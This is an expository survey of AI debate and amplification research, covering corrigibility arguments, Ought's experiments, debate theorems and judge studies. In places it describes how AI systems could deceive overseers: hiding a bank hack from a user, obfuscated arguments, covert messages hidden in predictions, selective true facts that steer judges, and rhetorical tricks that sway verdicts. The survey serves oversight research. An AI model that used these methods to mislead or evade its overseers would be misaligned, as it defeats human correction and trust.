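A good translator knows what a sentence means without consulting a list of rules, and often can't explain how. Wei Dai (2018) argues in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that understanding a request and helping the person who made it also depend on knowledge people can't put into words, and that people can apply this knowledge only when they see the whole request. A judge who works on small pieces of a request becomes too literal and doesn't notice when a sentence has a second meaning. If someone asks a system that works this way to make money, it might secretly hack into a bank because it doesn't know that its user would object.

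Christiano replied that he would consider this a failure of competence, which a competent system could probably avoid and people could recover from. He wanted to rule out a system that hides the hacking *because* it knows the user would stop it. His reply makes the restricted judge's job easier, since she only has to keep the system honest and open to correction. But it also means that her verdict is no longer the standard of what is good. Even a judge nobody can corrupt is of little use as ground truth if she can't tell that robbing a bank is wrong.

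The judge could instead learn about people's values from the outside world, but Wei Dai thinks the same problem would come back. If the system shows outsiders a lot of material when it consults them, it may corrupt them and then learn their corrupted values. If it shows them very little, they can't use most of what they know. A judge who stays isolated has only the moral understanding she started with.

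Simple steps can also add up to something nobody intended. Suppose one copy asks "What does the user want?" and the next asks what behaviour is best according to the answer. Each question sounds harmless, but together they lead the system to pursue an approximation of the user's values, which may give it a reason to resist correction. Christiano would have the second copy ask what she *should do*, given that the answer is only her best guess about the user's values. Wei Dai and Saunders both misunderstood his original explanation, and Wei Dai estimated that more than 80% of readers had too. People who see ten words at a time are unlikely to catch the difference, so somebody would have to work out the correct rules in advance. Saunders says people would then work out explicitly how to reason and the AI would learn from that, rather than learning to reason from people.

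Correcting mistakes is also harder. When a program mistranslates a sentence, a programmer can look at the intermediate results and see where they stop making sense, but a low-bandwidth judge sees too little to do this. One participant in the discussion suggested starting from the correct translation and asking, at each step, which lower-level answers would have to change. Wei Dai objected that when a system wrongly prefers one meaning to another, the error may be spread across everything that went into its estimates for the two meanings.

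Developers might also find such a system too weak to use. Wei Dai said the only way he knew to match the best machine translator was to have people act as the parts of a neural network, ignoring what the words mean. Christiano expected people could do better by asking about idioms, grammar and how a phrase is used in a large collection of texts. Wei Dai worried that those skills might be harder for a machine to learn than translation itself. Language models have since learned both to discuss grammar and to translate, so the example is dated, but a similar problem could arise with other skills.

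Judges who see a lot may be competent but corruptible, while judges who see very little may be trustworthy but incompetent. Saunders considered both extremes and didn't know whether there was a usable point in between.

### Whether a small core of reasoning is enough

Christiano accepts that a restricted judge loses abilities. His proposal depends on *universality*, the claim that a small core of simple questions and answers can support reasoning of any sophistication if people use it often enough. A judge limited this way may no longer know French, but she may still work out that the system should consult a dictionary or a translator, and how far to trust them. If human beings are capable of such reasoning, some finite core must exist, because a person can ask only finitely many questions in a lifetime. Nobody knows whether a core small enough to test would be enough.

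Derek Elkins of Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide up thinking, built a program that stores a person's answers and reuses them. He used it to evaluate two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a simple formal language that can express any computation. The program could then evaluate every other expression in the language from the stored answers, without further help. So a small number of human answers can be enough for unlimited computation. But each step in evaluating an expression has one correct result, which isn't true of deciding what younger workers owe to older ones. Christiano thought that, if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use a core people explicitly understand. Otherwise it would use a messy one learned from human behaviour.

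Another researcher told Wei Dai that low-bandwidth judges seemed unlikely to be competitive, and preferred to let people read normal messages after a filter had removed the strange ones. Filtering preserves most of the judge's competence, and the filter's job is easier than the judge's because it can reject whatever looks unusual without deciding whether it is true. But it would also reject unusual arguments that are correct, and it would let through attacks made of ordinary sentences, which is a serious gap if training selects for persuasive mistakes.

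Saunders suggests that developers could start with unrestricted judges. If these judges can divide a hard problem into manageable tasks, they might also be able to divide each task into tiny ones, and so design the restricted system themselves. If they can't divide the problem into manageable tasks, the restricted system would fail too. The approach is practical, but the judges have to remain uncorrupted until they finish the design. Saunders also suggests that unrestricted judges could be useful as a temporary measure, on limited tasks, while people look for a lasting solution.

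### Ought's experiments on divided work

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organizations. In most sessions, participants divided up the work of answering reading-comprehension questions from American college entrance tests. They usually had 90 seconds for each contribution. The organizers found that the time limit made the work frantic, and they became more optimistic about limiting message length, for example to 400 characters. That is about 70 words, well above even the limit Christiano considered unsafe, so the experiments are evidence about dividing work, not about low-bandwidth judges.

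Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one or two hours, and the participants finished only a few. Ought thought the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and described dividing the work as neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

In a second experiment, programmers took ten-minute turns at mathematical puzzles in a shared workspace for notes and code. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports that 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers took 281 turns, an average of about 70 minutes per puzzle, so many groups had little more time than a single person would have needed. Some volunteers couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, and Goldhaber and Evans draw no firm conclusion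 about how much dividing the work hurt performance.

On one puzzle, a mistake in a single line of code remained after 41 people had worked on it in turn, because ten minutes each was too short to understand the program and find the error. One player recalled opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. Players made the most progress when someone before them had left a clear next step that they could understand without knowing the rest of the problem.

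Ought (2020) then tested judges who saw only part of an argument. An expert read a whole film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. In the longest version, the expert supported the claim with several smaller claims, and each of those with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations as counterevidence. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence. The system accepted the original claim only if every step passed.

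Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. The system was right about 65% of the time when judges also saw quotations, and 69% when they saw the smaller claims too. In the longest version, it accepted 11 claims, ten of them true, but rejected 14 true ones. These are the best figures, because the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, and other cut-offs gave accuracies as low as 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. The experiment also couldn't establish that the longer arguments were better than the shorter ones.

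The false claims that got through showed a weakness in restricting what judges see. One was that a film is about high-school activists, supported by genuine quotations from a review that called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review would have realised that the characters were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered across the text, and no short quotation could convey it. The quotations misled the judges only because they saw nothing else. Limiting what a judge sees therefore makes some attacks harder, but it also makes it easy to mislead her by selecting the evidence she is shown.

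In other cases, the argument lacked a necessary piece of evidence and the judges didn't notice. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and the review contained no passage about what was missing. For later experiments, Ought proposed allowing explanations and using longer arguments divided into simpler steps. According to the forum page *Ought*, Andreas Stuhlmüller and a colleague had published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* by April 2022. The paper continued the idea of judging a system's steps as well as its results.

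## Extending judgement beyond what the judge can check

In Ought's test of divided arguments, judges ruled on every step, which takes many rulings when an argument is long. *Debate* needs a ruling on only one step. Two AI systems argue in front of the judge, one of them picks the step it considers weakest, and her verdict on that step settles the question. If this works, a judge who can check one small step can supervise answers she could never read in full.

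### From a claim to a single step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a training game. Two systems see the same question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, and training rewards winning. After training, a system can answer without a debate.

Suppose the question is whether the pension fund will still be able to pay in 2050, and one system, the proponent, claims that it will. The debate might go as follows:

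1. The proponent divides its claim into three, about future contributions, investment returns and how long pensioners will live.
2. The other system, the critic, disputes the claim about lifespans.
3. The proponent divides that claim by occupation, and the critic disputes the figure for builders.
4. The proponent says that the figure comes from a national table, and the critic says that the table gives a different number.
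5. The judge looks up the number, and whichever system is right about it wins.

The judge never assesses contributions or investments. If the original claim is false and the proponent has divided it properly, at least one part is false, and a good critic will pick a false part. If the claim is true, the proponent can defend it with true statements at every step. The critic can't switch to investments halfway through, because a system that changes its line of attack loses.

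All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. They say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

### What perfect play could decide

"AI Safety via Debate" also proves a theorem about an idealized version of debate in which the judge is a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. With perfect play and a polynomial number of turns, debate before this judge can decide every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. They include finding the best move in a game with a limited number of turns. A judge who checks a single system's answer, with no critic, can decide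 only the problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can decide so much. Suppose the proponent says there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. It must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If it correctly reports 41,538 in the lower half, it has to claim 36,961 in the upper half, which is one too many. The critic disputes the upper half, the proponent splits that half in two, and they repeat this until, after 20 rounds, they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to check that the parts add up in each round and then test that last number. For primes below a 300-digit number, no computer could test every candidate, but about 1,000 rounds would be enough.

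Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy because they don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They also give reasons to doubt human judges. People tend to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion, so a correct rebuttal may not persuade them to give up a common mistake. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, but a debate examines only one. The proponent can state how much weight it gives each piece, and the critic can dispute those weights, but people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

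### The human oracle

A program can test whether a number is prime, but not whether a pension reform is fair. To cover such questions, theorists add a *human oracle*, O, a black box that answers as a person would. If M is a set of instructions that can include queries to O, the right answer to a question x is defined as M^O(x), the result of following M with O answering every query.

For example, M might describe the lives of 1,000 typical workers under the reform, ask a person whether each gets a fair deal, and approve the reform if the person says yes for at least 600. If people would say yes for about 700, the reform counts as fair, and the mathematics doesn't allow for them being mistaken. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes this assumption explicit, stating that formal work on debate treats human judgements as defining what is correct.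 HCH can also serve as M, with each short consultation as one call to the oracle.

The oracle is also the reason the theory relies on two competing systems. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have known how a single powerful but untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of the result of a long computation. These *interactive proofs* exploit the mathematical structure of the computation. The main theorems about them fail when the computation calls on a black box such as the oracle, but debate still works.

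### Doubly-efficient debate

In the 2018 version, an honest debater might need exponentially more computation than any real system has. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Their main tool is *cross-examination*, in which the proponent writes out the whole computation, including its prediction of every human answer, and the critic points to one step it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For the tree of 1,111,111 one-hour consultations, this would replace 127 years of human thought with one hour on the disputed answer.

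That works if people always answer the same question the same way. When answers vary, the proponent must predict how often people would say yes. In the paper's example, a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and the instructions exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. The proponent excludes a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would find such a flaw in it. If the critic objects, the judge asks many people and compares the share who find a flaw with the predicted three-quarters.

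Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long computation, so the theorem requires the final result not to depend too sharply on any of the probabilities. A computation M satisfies this condition with constant K if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K × D,

where D is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of saying yes to any question. If M asks one question and reports the answer, K is about 1. If it takes a majority over 99 questions on which people are evenly split, K is about 8, because raising every probability from 50% to 51% raises the chance of a yes majority from 50% to about 58%. If it requires 100 yes answers in a row, K is 100. When each probability drops from 100% to 99%, the chance of getting all 100 drops to 37%.

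The number of human answers the protocol needs when the critic objects is

r = 192d² log 100, with d = 150K rounded up.

With the natural logarithm, this is about 20 million answers for K = 1, 1.3 billion for K = 8 and 200 billion for K = 100, all to the same question. The protocol requires so many because the share of people who say yes must be very close to the prediction, within 1/600 for K = 1. The constants also leave a wide margin, since 600,000 answers would normally be enough to measure a share that precisely. The researchers checked a version of the theorem with a computer proof assistant, and they advise readers to trust that version's constants, which differ from those in the paper.

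The value of r doesn't depend on the length of the computation, which is what matters for the theory. If K is the same, a computation with a trillion steps needs no more human answers than one with a million. But with these constants, the protocol saves human effort only if M would otherwise need tens of millions of judgements. If K grows as fast as the square root of the number of steps, the protocol saves no effort even for very long computations.

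### Flaws that neither side can find

Doubly-efficient debate also requires the proponent to write out an argument that people could, in principle, check from beginning to end. In the 2018 version, the proponent only had to expand the parts that the critic disputed. But that version had a weakness, the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it had appeared in experiments. A dishonest proponent can divide a false claim into parts so that both sides know there is a mistake somewhere, but neither can find it.

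Prime numbers again provide an example. Suppose the proponent claims that the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long, is itself prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The proponent divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false, but has to guess which. The proponent then divides the chosen interval into ten more, and so on. After six rounds, the critic has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of having chosen an interval that contains a factor, so it almost always loses despite being right.

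*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) replaces the critic, who had to find the false part of a claim, with an *estimator*, who only has to say how probable each part is. The proponent, here called the *prover*, then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. The prover earns a reward only if it is right about the direction of the error. If exactly one of ten parts is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% probability of being true and still say that the whole claim is certainly false. The prover will usually pick a true part, where the estimator is off by only ten percentage points, and another round of the same strategy reduces the error to one point.

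An honest prover can also lose under these rules if its argument is too delicate. The protocol therefore requires *stability*. A division is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be reversed to overturn that majority, so ρ = 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, reversing one is enough, so ρ = 50.

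Stability is necessary for the protocol to be useful, but not for it to be safe. When the prover can find only unstable divisions, it loses on average whether or not it is right, so developers get no answers from such arguments, right or wrong. The protocol also has practical drawbacks. In a debate of d rounds, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 1/4,096 when ρ = 4 and d = 5. The estimator's computation also grows at least in proportion to 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts in each division. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

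An earlier preprint of the paper contained an error in the main theorem, because its definition of stability didn't support the proof. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and corrected the error. A mathematical guarantee for AI oversight can therefore be wrong even when it looks convincing enough to publish.

### Protocols from 2026

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. The critic can either show that the proponent's division is too sensitive, in which case the proponent loses, or pick a part at random with probabilities the protocol prescribes. If the claim is false, the part picked is also false with probability at least 1/ρ. With ρ = 4, 99 parts per division and five rounds, a single debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/1,024, so about 4,700 debates expose it with 99% probability.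 Checking every part of the full argument would take 9.5 billion judgements. For every question, honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas the prover–estimator protocol's guarantee against a dishonest prover holds only on average.

They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Further progress would require assuming something about how people judge, for example that their answers to similar questions are related.

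Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to relying on two systems because debate assumes that the systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. They find the assumption of truthfulness particularly worrying. Their protocols use a single prover, but most of them require the computation to be *ε-robust*, meaning that its result stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A prover that reports a false result must then have misreported more than that fraction of the answers. With ε = 1%, 300 random checks find at least one false report with probability 95%. If the result depends on every answer, someone has to check them all. The protocols need additional steps to ensure that the prover reports the questions correctly too.

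The most efficient of these protocols relies on cryptography. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) avoid cryptography by resetting the AI to a saved state between questions, so that it can't adjust one answer to fit another. In a test with a simple image classifier as the oracle, the verifier needed about 76 of the classifier's answers to check a computation that used 67 million. But the guarantee fails if the AI can store information anywhere the reset doesn't reach, such as on another computer.

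| Protocol | AI systems | Condition on the argument | Human judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Two | Written out in full, with small K | In proportion to K² |
| Prover–estimator debate | Two | Stable, with few parts per division | At the end of each debate, over many debates |
| Li and colleagues' debate | Two | Stable | Roughly ρᵈ debates, with one ruling each |
| Single prover | One | ε-robust | About 1/ε at best |
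| Single prover with resets | One, without outside memory | ε-robust | About 1/ε |

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how much of a debate the judge has to read. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and there is no random variation, she reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a computation of s elementary operations. For a billion operations, this is about 33 bits. The judge uses 30 of them to read which operation the critic disputes, and the other three to read its two inputs and the result the proponent claims. So in theory the amount a judge can read is hardly a limit, and much more depends on whether she rules correctly on what she reads.

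### When the oracle is wrong

Asking 20 million people the same question averages out random variation in their answers, but it doesn't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) left open whether debate can work with an oracle that is wrong about some questions.

Irving, then at the UK's AI Security Institute, proposed a partial solution in May 2025. Suppose people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution, but nobody knows which ones. The critic may choose any class of questions that makes up at most ε of the distribution and change the human answers to them. The proponent wins only if its argument still holds after those changes. If both systems have unlimited computing power, the proponent can win exactly when some argument for its claim holds under every set of errors of that size.

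For example, let ε be 1%, and suppose the proponent has three arguments for the pension reform, based on health, incomes and public opinion. Each relies on a separate class of questions that makes up 0.6% of the distribution, so the critic can rewrite the answers in one class but not in two. The proponent wins if each argument is enough by itself, but loses if the case needs all three.

The choice of the distribution μ matters a great deal. Suppose people are wrong about only 0.5% of the questions they ordinarily meet, all about very strange cases, and the AI systems learn to end every debate on a strange case. The error rate for the questions in debates is then 100%. If μ is the ordinary distribution, the critic can rewrite the answers to all the strange questions, which prevents wrong results but also stops the proponent from using such questions to defend a true claim. If μ is the distribution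 of questions in debates, the assumption that people make few errors is false. Developers can observe which questions come up in debates, but they may not know the ordinary distribution.

In practice, the class of rewritten questions may also be far too large to list. Irving suggested saving a copy of the critic before the debate and asking it whether to reject each question, resetting it each time. The copy would need to have thought through a great many questions in advance. He was unsure how much of the guarantee would remain once the systems had limited computing power.

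Wei Dai asked how anyone could find out what ε is. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but many of the questions developers would ask people have no independent answers to check theirs against. Irving replied that more time, expertise and people can sometimes produce better answers, and comparing these with the original answers would give some idea of ε if developers knew the distribution. They could also raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little, though he admitted this "isn't amazing".

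Comparing a judge with better judges can measure the errors that the better judges avoid, but not the errors of an idealized judge, because no better judge is available. Raising ε until progress stops finds the strictest test that a useful system can pass, but that test may be weaker than safety requires. For example, if people are wrong about 5% of questions but the system is useful only when ε is at most 1%, this method recommends 1%.

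Another objection in the discussion replaced people with an oracle that determines whether any given computer program will eventually stop. The critic can change the oracle's answers for a fraction ε of all programs. The programs relevant to a debate about one program are such a tiny fraction of the total that the critic can change the answers for all of them, and the proponent loses unless it can prove its claim without the oracle. Human errors may likewise be rare overall but affect every question that decides a particular dispute.

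### Philosophy that takes a long time

Irving also suggested a way to handle questions unlike anything people ordinarily judge. Developers could check a formal specification of part of the subject against human answers to familiar questions, then rely on the specification for the rest. Wei Dai thought this would fail for philosophy because it makes progress too slowly. Formal solutions to philosophical problems have often looked good at first but turned out to be flawed, and he knew of none that had lasted. His examples were decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical account of ideal prediction.

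Irving counted both as successes because he saw them as similar to Newtonian physics, which is wrong in general but correct enough over a wide range of cases. Wei Dai answered that nobody can formally describe the range in which the philosophical theories are right. He said an AI that had to answer every physics question with Newton's laws could fail disastrously, especially if it had adversaries. He also worried that human philosophy is path dependent and too fragile to withstand much optimization pressure.

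Irving then argued, more modestly, that even if people can't find the better theory, debate might establish that their current theory doesn't settle a question because no one has tested the theory in that range. Physicists, for example, noticed where Newton's laws failed long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. The system would decline to answer such questions and stay useful elsewhere. Irving accepted that this limits what the system can do, and that the limit could be fatal if safety depended on having the better theory, for instance in a contest between several AIs.

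The plan is reasonable for questions a system can safely leave unanswered. But in training, someone still has to decide how to score a refusal compared with acting on a doubtful theory.

Another participant distinguished questions whose right answer takes a lot of work to find, which also arise in technical subjects, from questions, including ethical ones, that have no ground truth and require people to deliberate about what they want. The participant considered choosing the wrong kind of deliberation a real danger, but a separate problem from making debate work. The two problems are separate as far as the theorems are concerned, because the theorems apply to whatever instructions M contains. If M prescribes a bad way to deliberate, a perfect debate protocol will enforce the results of that deliberation.

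Zhang and colleagues include human error in their mathematical model. A person checks an AI's claim by asking for details, accepts it after enough successful checks, and rejects it at the first failure. The bound on the probability of accepting a false claim depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly, and both figures have to be supplied for each application. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one of them. Checking a requirement at random misses the problem 95% of the time, so it takes 59 checks to reduce the risk of accepting the schedule below 5%. But if the person wrongly fails a satisfied requirement once in every 100 checks, a perfect schedule passes all 59 checks only 55% of the time. The model also excludes claims without a definite truth value, so it is better suited to asking whether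 a pension fund can meet its obligations than whether a pension reform is fair.

### Steering the judge with true statements

Even a debate that ends in the correct verdict can mislead the judge about something else. If the pension fund is solvent, the proponent may have dozens of true arguments that it is. One is based on the taxes that immigrants pay, and another on how early in life builders die. Either would win the debate, but they leave the judge with different impressions of who supports the system and who loses by it. A proponent trained only to win has no reason to prefer one winning argument over another, so any other aim it has can determine which one it uses.

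*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this freedom in doubly-efficient debate. The judge can measure human opinion only approximately, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors in the proponent's predictions. A proponent can therefore shift its predictions slightly up or down, depending on some fact unrelated to the question, without noticeably reducing its chance of winning. Each shift conveys very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The debate can thus carry a message the judge never asked for, even though each prediction is accurate enough to pass and the verdict is right.

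As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the critic also look for errors that persist across several rounds. This gives the judge more work and limits only the kind of message they analysed. It wouldn't stop a proponent from choosing which true facts about pensions to mention. Their mathematical result is about the information available to the judge, and they did not test whether people's opinions change.

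The other theorems treat the human oracle as fixed, but real judges remember what they hear. After a year of hearing accurate but selectively chosen facts about builders, a judge may give different answers about fairness. If her answers define what is fair, the debates would then have changed the definition without any false statements or wrong verdicts. Real people can't forget each debate as the copies in HCH would. Developers could use new judges every time, although AI systems might have influenced those people too.

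### Theorems that hold for any oracle

The theorems remove a serious obstacle for someone who already accepts a human-rooted definition of aligned behaviour. HCH may require a million consultations, and a more ambitious definition far more, but developers could train a system to match the definition while asking people only a small share of the questions. This supports the hope that a training signal can stay right, in the sense of agreeing with M^O, as systems become more capable. However, the theorems describe systems that play well, and training may not produce such systems. The theorems also require arguments that are stable, robust or short enough to write out, and most require a capable system that will argue the honest side.

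None of the theorems is evidence that people judge well, because the proofs hold for *any* oracle. They would still hold if we replaced careful judges with people who approve of slavery, or with a fixed table of random answers. An argument that deceives nearly everyone who hears it also counts as sound if M asks people directly whether it is sound. To prevent that, whoever writes M has to know which questions people answer badly, and write instructions that avoid those questions or check the answers in another way.

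## Experiments with real judges and stronger systems

Only experiments can show how well people judge, and researchers have mostly run them on ordinary online workers with limited time. If these workers can pick out the truth with an AI's help, a calm and well-informed judge should also be able to on similar questions. If they fail, an idealized judge might still succeed. To find out, researchers have to improve the judge's conditions and see whether the errors go away, and few have done so.

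In most of the experiments, researchers choose questions whose answers they know and the judges don't. They also give the AI an advantage in knowledge over the judge, either by using a more capable model or by letting it read a document the judge can't see. They then compare the judge's accuracy with and without some form of help.

Experiments can test an oversight method against a baseline that is too easy to beat. In *consultancy*, a single AI argues for one answer. If the researchers assign it the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores only 50%. In *open consultancy*, the AI argues for the answer it would have given anyway. If that answer is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees scores 75%, and an oversight method with lower accuracy is worse than simply accepting the AI's answer.

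### Agreeing with the AI

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the transcripts. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6), and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

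This strategy can beat the model without any scrutiny of its reasoning. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time whether she knows the answer or not. If she copies the model whenever she doesn't know, she scores

30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%.

Her advantage comes entirely from things she knows and the model doesn't, so it disappears once the model knows everything she does.

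The transcripts don't prove that people did this, since harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. The pattern was also absent from questions about long stories, where participants could rarely answer from their own knowledge because they had no time to read the full story. The explanation therefore accounts for only part of the earlier success.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people chatted with an older model, GPT-3.5, about difficult questions with two possible answers. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. People who also read short AI-written arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

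In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each of two answers was, read GPT-4's answer, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants did no better than if they had accepted all its answers.

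The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answers, which is a reasonable ground for a little more confidence. If, for example, the AI is right 75% of the time, and research turns up an apparent contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, then finding no contradiction should raise a participant's confidence from 75% to 80%, and finding one should lower it to 33%. Her average confidence across all the wrong answers should therefore fall to 66%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which supports the researchers' diagnosis of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

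Everyone in the experiment saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so we can't tell how much seeing it first contributed to the bias. The task was also very hard for non-experts. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer. A judge with a surgeon's knowledge wouldn't need such hints. The researchers acknowledge that confirmation bias may also be weaker in expert judges, but they didn't test this.

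### Debates before human judges

The first trials of short debates, in 2022, didn't make judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) then found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debates between strong language models helped both human and AI judges in the same setup, and that more persuasive debaters improved the judges' accuracy. Some of this benefit came from debaters quoting the hidden text. Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave AI judges the same information as the debaters and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Later researchers have therefore mostly dropped the hidden text, tried harder comparisons such as open consultancy,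 and begun to train systems on judges' verdicts.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people in five experiments on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Participants chose between a true and a false statement on the topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy in the consultancy group did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

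These results are encouraging but modest. Guessing would score 50%, and the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and finished nine points above it, so the groups' final scores differ by much less than their gains. Combining judges' verdicts in groups, with votes weighted by confidence, helped, and accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. But letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing to what they had learned by reading it. In the combined data from the debate and discussion experiments, 74% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right, compared with 61% of all verdicts. Developers could train only on confident verdicts, though a system might then learn to make judges confident in wrong answers.

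The paper's title is too sweeping about AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which might be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models started far above the human judges, probably because their training data included the relevant facts, so they had less room to improve. Still, developers can't assume that a method that helps people will also help the AI judges that might replace them.

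A gain in average accuracy can also hide the influence of rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories they hadn't read. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, by making them longer, adding professional jargon, including logical fallacies, or trying to make an early impression stick in the judge's mind. They applied each technique to the right side in some debates and to the wrong side in others, to separate its influence from that of the truth.

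On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Between two evenly matched sides, the one using a technique would win about 59% of the time. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so judges who found them more convincing weren't necessarily making a mistake.

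Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. The result therefore overstates how persuasive a typical rhetorical technique is. But training also selects for whatever wins, so developers should worry more about selected techniques than typical ones. The human judges earned a small bonus for being right and had to read every turn, which suggests that carelessness doesn't fully explain the effect.

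### Verdicts as a training reward

Two studies from 2026 tested whether debate produces better training rewards, using AI judges weaker than the systems they judged. Human verdicts are too slow and expensive for most such experiments, and a developer might well use an older model to supervise a newer one.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles. The same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so it needed help only with checking the solution. The paper compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the strong model defended its solution without a critic.

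The researchers scored judges from 0 to 100 on how well they recognised both correct and incorrect solutions. The critic raised this score by about 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, and made no significant difference in the other two. One of the three gains halved, to about 7 points, with simpler instructions. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, which matters in training because each wrong approval rewards a mistake.

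In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A critic can make a claim easy to check, for example by giving an input on which a program fails. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also used the most capable models. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement over the critic's opening statement alone.

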